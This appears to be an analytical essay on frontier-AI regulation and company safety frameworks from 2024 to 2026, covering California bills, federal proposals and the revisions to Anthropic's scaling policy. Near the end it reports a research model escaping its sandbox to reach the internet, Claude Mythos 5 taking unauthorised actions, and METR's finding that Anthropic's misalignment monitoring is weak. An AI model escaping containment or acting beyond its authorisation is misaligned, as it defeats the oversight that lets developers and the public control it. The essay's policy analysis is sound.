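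This was a reasonable argument about who should regulate, but no federal equivalent of the bill existed. The federal measures OpenAI praised were mostly voluntary commitments, research support and backing for a government safety institute. The bill also included a clause stating that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. Wiener told startup founders that he had no confidence the federal government would act, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

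Google and Meta had objected to versions of the bill that predated the August amendments. The Markup reported that Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would force companies to meet standards "that don't exist" and place unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted his letter.

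Meta had particular reason to worry because it released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them, yet the bill required reasonable care over some modified versions as well as the original. The final text partly addressed this concern. The duty to be able to shut a model down covered only copies the developer controlled, and harm counted only if the developer's own work had caused or materially enabled it.

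### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in high-risk settings. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

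His first objection is right that cost is a flawed threshold, since it is only a rough guide to danger. But this is a less convincing reason to have no rule at all, because the models above the threshold were still the most likely to reach new dangerous abilities first. His second objection is wrong about how the bill worked. A large model with only harmless abilities would have needed a protocol, tests and audits, but the bill would not have barred its release.

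### Did the opponents reject a ban?

SB 1047 was a conditional rule. It banned no capability in itself, and a developer whose model posed an unreasonable risk could release the model once safeguards made the risk reasonable. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, all four companies had promised to meet a similar condition. Within three months, three of them were opposing SB 1047, which would have made such a condition enforceable in court for releases.

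The opponents were therefore rejecting an enforceable version of the approach they had accepted voluntarily. Their objections could still be sincere, because a company can revise its own threshold if it misjudges it but could have been sued for misjudging "unreasonable risk". Meta was right that the industry had no agreed standard for telling reasonable risk from unreasonable risk. But the lack of a standard also weakens the voluntary frameworks, in which each company decides for itself what counts as enough. The Markup also reported Wiener's answer, which was that nobody knows who will run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they will face.

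### SB 53 makes disclosure compulsory

In 2025, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on the risks of new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. It also protects whistleblowers. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They have 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047.

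SB 53 does not include SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. Its maximum penalty is $1 million, compared with at least $10 million for a first offence under SB 1047. SB 53 makes the companies' promises legally binding but lets the companies decide what to promise, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. Anthropic had identified this problem with relying on transparency alone in 2024.

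Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature. The Assembly's analysis lists trade groups among the opponents. Anthropic praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued the previous attempt, SB 1047. That criticism fits the early drafts of SB 1047 better than the version that reached Newsom. In August 2024, Anthropic had described the protocols in the amended bill as flexible policies whose details were up to the companies.

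OpenAI's record on SB 53 is less straightforward. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53. But OpenAI did not endorse the bill in its open letter to Newsom in August 2025, while the bill was pending. The letter urged California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI and Meta both welcomed the law after Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. OpenAI's claim of support is therefore true of the enacted law, but misleading if it implies that the company campaigned for the bill.

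Some of the industry's money also went into elections. In August 2025 Meta started a political committee to support California candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund another committee, Leading the Future, which later campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. Brockman gave the money personally, but his donations conflicted with OpenAI's stated position, since Lehane now lists the RAISE Act among the laws the company has supported. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

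### From disclosure to government approval

By June 2026, Amodei considered disclosure inadequate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had favoured transparency first because nobody could yet describe the risks well enough to write precise rules. Claude Mythos Preview, a model with serious cyber abilities, had convinced him that this stage was over. He proposed that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass safety tests. Qualified third parties would examine every model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

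Amodei had told Newsom less than two years earlier that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, so his change of position followed the reasoning he had already given. It also brought him close to the original SB 1047, which allowed enforcement before harm occurred, a provision Anthropic had opposed. He went further than the bill on testing, because he now wanted qualified outsiders to test models and the bill left that to their developers. He left room for tougher rules if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

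OpenAI moved in the same direction in September, when Lehane called for mandatory national rules that would apply to the few frontier laboratories and depend on a model's capabilities. The rules would include common tests, independent assessment, incident reports and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He wanted governments to set safety standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not say that a regulator should be able to block a particular model.

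He also abandoned the argument against state laws that OpenAI had used in 2024. He wrote that states should "continue to move to fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, and that their laws could become a national baseline. He endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on standards for AI auditors. He admitted that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before the recent jump in capabilities.

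### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and that Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

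The threshold for government action matters more than the wording on state laws. On that threshold, Anthropic's private draft asked for considerably less than its chief executive, Amodei, had asked for publicly in June. He had wanted the government to be able to block a model whose risks were unacceptable. A risk can be unacceptable without being imminent, for example if a model could help to make a pathogen but nobody is known to be planning an attack. The draft would also have required the government to prove its case in court, possibly after the release, and with much of the evidence held by the developer.

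Amodei's November essay went back to the stronger position. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he now wants from legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public was unacceptable, through a defined administrative process.
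- Embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

He also wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed with both points. These points and the licensing of evaluators address most of the criticism of the October draft. But they are still principles, and how much power a regulator gets will depend on the legal wording.

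Amodei's proposed speed limit comes closest to a prohibition. He suggested that one way to impose it is a waiting period during which a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

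The length of the wait makes a large difference if AI comes to do most of the research. If everything except the wait took no time, a company could complete about 26 rounds of self-improvement a year with a 14-day wait, but only about four with a 90-day wait. Developing a new model currently takes months, so a 14-day wait gives staff some time to study each model but barely delays the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore a useful precaution today, but it would do little to stop the runaway process that the speed limit is supposed to prevent.

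### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, between the OpenAI and Anthropic proposals, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

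Much of the Sanders and Casar bill is conditional regulation. Once the rules exist, an advanced model that falls short of superintelligence could be approved, much as an aircraft is. Amodei's licensed tests would serve a similar purpose. However, the bill would stop frontier development until the rules are ready. This gives companies a strong reason to help finish the rules, but it also lets a slow or hostile administration prolong the pause indefinitely. Amodei would let development continue while Congress legislates, so the companies would benefit from delay.

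The permanent ban is a red line, since no safeguard or later scientific consensus would lift it without a new law. The first half of its definition would be hard to apply, because AI systems already exceed people at many cognitive tasks and a regulator would have to decide how many more they must master before they exceed human ability as a whole. The second half is closer to a capability threshold, and a regulator could at least try to test for it.

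Support for the bill from inside the industry came from individuals. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, endorsed it, as did Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. The companies' own positions are hard to reconcile with supporting the bill. Two weeks before it appeared, Lehane wrote that AI developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", a condition that a company could hope to meet. Two months after the bill appeared, Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

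Cappelletti gave the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass. That would include the companies' milder proposals.

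## Do the companies' own rules bind them?

Critics of company safety frameworks say that the companies choose the capability thresholds, judge for themselves whether a model has reached one, may relax their safeguards if rivals do, and can rewrite the rules before the rules constrain them. Laws such as SB 53 only partly address these criticisms, because they require a company to follow its framework but let the company decide what goes in it. The best test of the criticisms is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the frameworks, which went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

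### The pause commitment and its exceptions

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to keep them safe. Staff would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level, so that it could not reach that level between tests.

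If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

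The policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic gave the example of a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which AI could help to stop. Even then, the company would consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible. In a footnote, it rejected the excuse that rivals' models were just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which responded to the British government's interest in such policies, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

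The exception grew in October 2024. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. The exception no longer required an extreme emergency, although the rival's actions still had to pose a serious risk to the world. Yet in the summary of its May 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought the promise much firmer than it was.

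OpenAI added its own competitor clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but that is a weak limit if the rival has almost none.

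So both companies have written themselves permission to relax if rivals do. Anthropic replaced its clause before ever invoking it.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Williams and Freund point out that under version 2, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts with weaker promises and adds to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

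| Subject | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards are missing, with exceptions | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected of Anthropic at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | From 2025, a written case for safety once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | No such duty; one higher threshold remains |
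| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed, without explanation |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required for models that reach the threshold | Kept |
| Internal oversight | Responsible Scaling Officer and anonymous reporting by staff | Kept |
| Risk Reports | No equivalent | Every three to six months, covering released models and the riskier internal ones |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | No equivalent | Public safety goals that do not bind the company |
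| Outside review of risk reports | No equivalent | Compulsory if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions |

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it did not promise to delay a model until it had done so.

Some later amendments strengthened outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. In July, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but it narrowed access inside the company. Previously, all regular-clearance staff could read the unredacted reports. Now at least 200 employees can, and the others see a minimally redacted version.

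### The case for dropping it

Anthropic's first reason was that capability tests had proved ambiguous. When it announced the change, Anthropic explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. The ambiguity left Anthropic with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

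Its second reason was that one company could not meet the strictest standards alone. RAND, an American research institute, has defined a level of security meant to stop the world's most capable state hackers. RAND calls that level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a third reason, speaking for himself. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. If the company had declared one crossed, it would have had to slow down or stop, potentially for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

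This part of the defence confirms from the inside why critics distrust companies that judge their own models. If a finding would badly harm the people who make it, they have a reason not to make it. Anthropic responded by reducing the penalty for the finding. It could also have kept the penalty and given the judgement to somebody who would not face it, although no company can create a regulator by itself. Karnofsky partly accepts this. He writes that regulators might conclude from the change that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and that they would be right.

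### Two verdicts on the rewrite

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later warmed to it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and either fallen behind or used the competitor clause, which would have given the company a reason to understate the risk it added. Dropping the commitment openly seemed better to them than either option. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

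They still complained that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level, and that neither would have been much of a burden. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap, for example, was to find ways round the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September 2026, and met the goal nearly three months early. The work is useful and no binding rule required it, but Anthropic both set the goal and decided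 that it had been met.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to abandon the promise openly than to break it quietly, but objects that people had relied on it. He quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, scolded a critic who found the conditions for a pause unclear. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, thinks the Hubinger exchange is a poor example, but concedes that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as firmer than they were.

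Anthropic always reserved the right to amend its policy. This fairly answers the accusation that it broke its own rules, but not the complaint that it won trust with a promise its staff described as firm. Karnofsky himself holds Anthropic responsible for giving that impression.

Anthropic's old policy achieved more than Mowshowitz suggests when he concludes that the company now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". Defending a model against jailbreaks needed cooperation from departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without something like the policy. Although the rules changed the company's behaviour when compliance was difficult but feasible, they did not bind it once it expected compliance to mean stopping.

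### Moving the thresholds

Anthropic has changed rules several times shortly before they would have mattered. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 safeguards before it trained a model that needed ASL-3, the level below. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. Seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It also narrowed the security standard eight days before that release.

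The threshold for automated research is a more serious case. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, and so had not reached the threshold that required a written case for safety. It admitted that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was getting harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

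Anthropic then revised the higher threshold that remained. Since July, a model crosses it in one of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress doubles in speed, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

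Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81, because the second year's growth builds on the first.

Under the second test, AI could make research dramatically faster without crossing the threshold, as long as something else, such as a shortage of computing power, kept overall progress steady. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not runaway. This definition is coherent, but the same threshold determines when heavily redacted reports must have outside review and when Anthropic's promises to delay take effect. The company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research for some time before either applied. No evidence shows that Anthropic set the threshold to keep a particular model below it, but its choice of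 threshold did not need any outsider's agreement.

### What outside assessors found

In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic at the top. A company that adopted the best practice from every existing framework would have reached only 52%. Most frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear thresholds for pausing development. The scores measure only the written frameworks, so a company could score well and behave badly, or the reverse. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which made its threshold for pausing less definite.

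Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR assessed Anthropic's argument in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

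METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. The review upheld Anthropic's conclusion, but on grounds that will weaken as the company's models improve.

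### Did a rule cause the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI kept a written stopping rule, and its Astra model was a test case for it. Accounts differ on whether Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity or only might have, because OpenAI's assessment changed between announcements. On 7 August the company said a Critical ability was possible, and by 1 September it had found abilities that match its description of the level.

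On 18 August, between those announcements, OpenAI said it was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. A threshold in its framework prompted the pause. Under the framework, the expected response was to halt further development, but OpenAI's executives chose which training to stop and for how long. At the time, the company was also promising to rewrite the framework.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. It followed the sandbox escape, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The Preparedness Framework ties halts to capability levels, not to incidents like this one, so the pause seems to have been a new decision that the framework didn't require.

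OpenAI then turned some of what it had learned into standing procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff must also pass a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These procedures are more concrete than most promises in the frameworks, because an inspector could time the 35 seconds, but OpenAI still decides when to order a halt.

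Anthropic also paused, after giving up its promise to do so. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents were reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the release of its next frontier model by six weeks. The filters against misuse had fallen short of the standard Anthropic believed a more capable model needed, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company also limited its own employees' use of the model and said it might extend the delay in January.

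Nothing in the July policy clearly obliged Anthropic to wait in either case. The company had written only that it "would strongly consider pausing" outside the scenarios it listed. The pause commitment, by contrast, never forced a pause in its two and a half years. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself to do so. But two cases are a small sample, and both came in an alarming year, when AI agents had broken into real systems and the public was watching.

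A long pause that made a company lose its position would be a harder test. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at important cost. Amodei does call the recent delays costly. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the November news, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much harm.

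### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, twelve days before that announcement, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the loss of the pause commitment. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #86* reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

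The history of the policy supports the complaint about the pause commitment. The accusation of racing is harder to settle. In his November essay, Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the field, but says it also has more influence on its rivals' safety practices. He concedes that Anthropic has surely made many mistakes but argues that its record validates the strategy. He says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

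Outsiders cannot easily check what those choices cost, but they can more easily check the models now that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access similar to an employee's. That weakens the charge that nobody else can see the evidence. Under the policy, however, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough, and the evaluators cannot overrule them.
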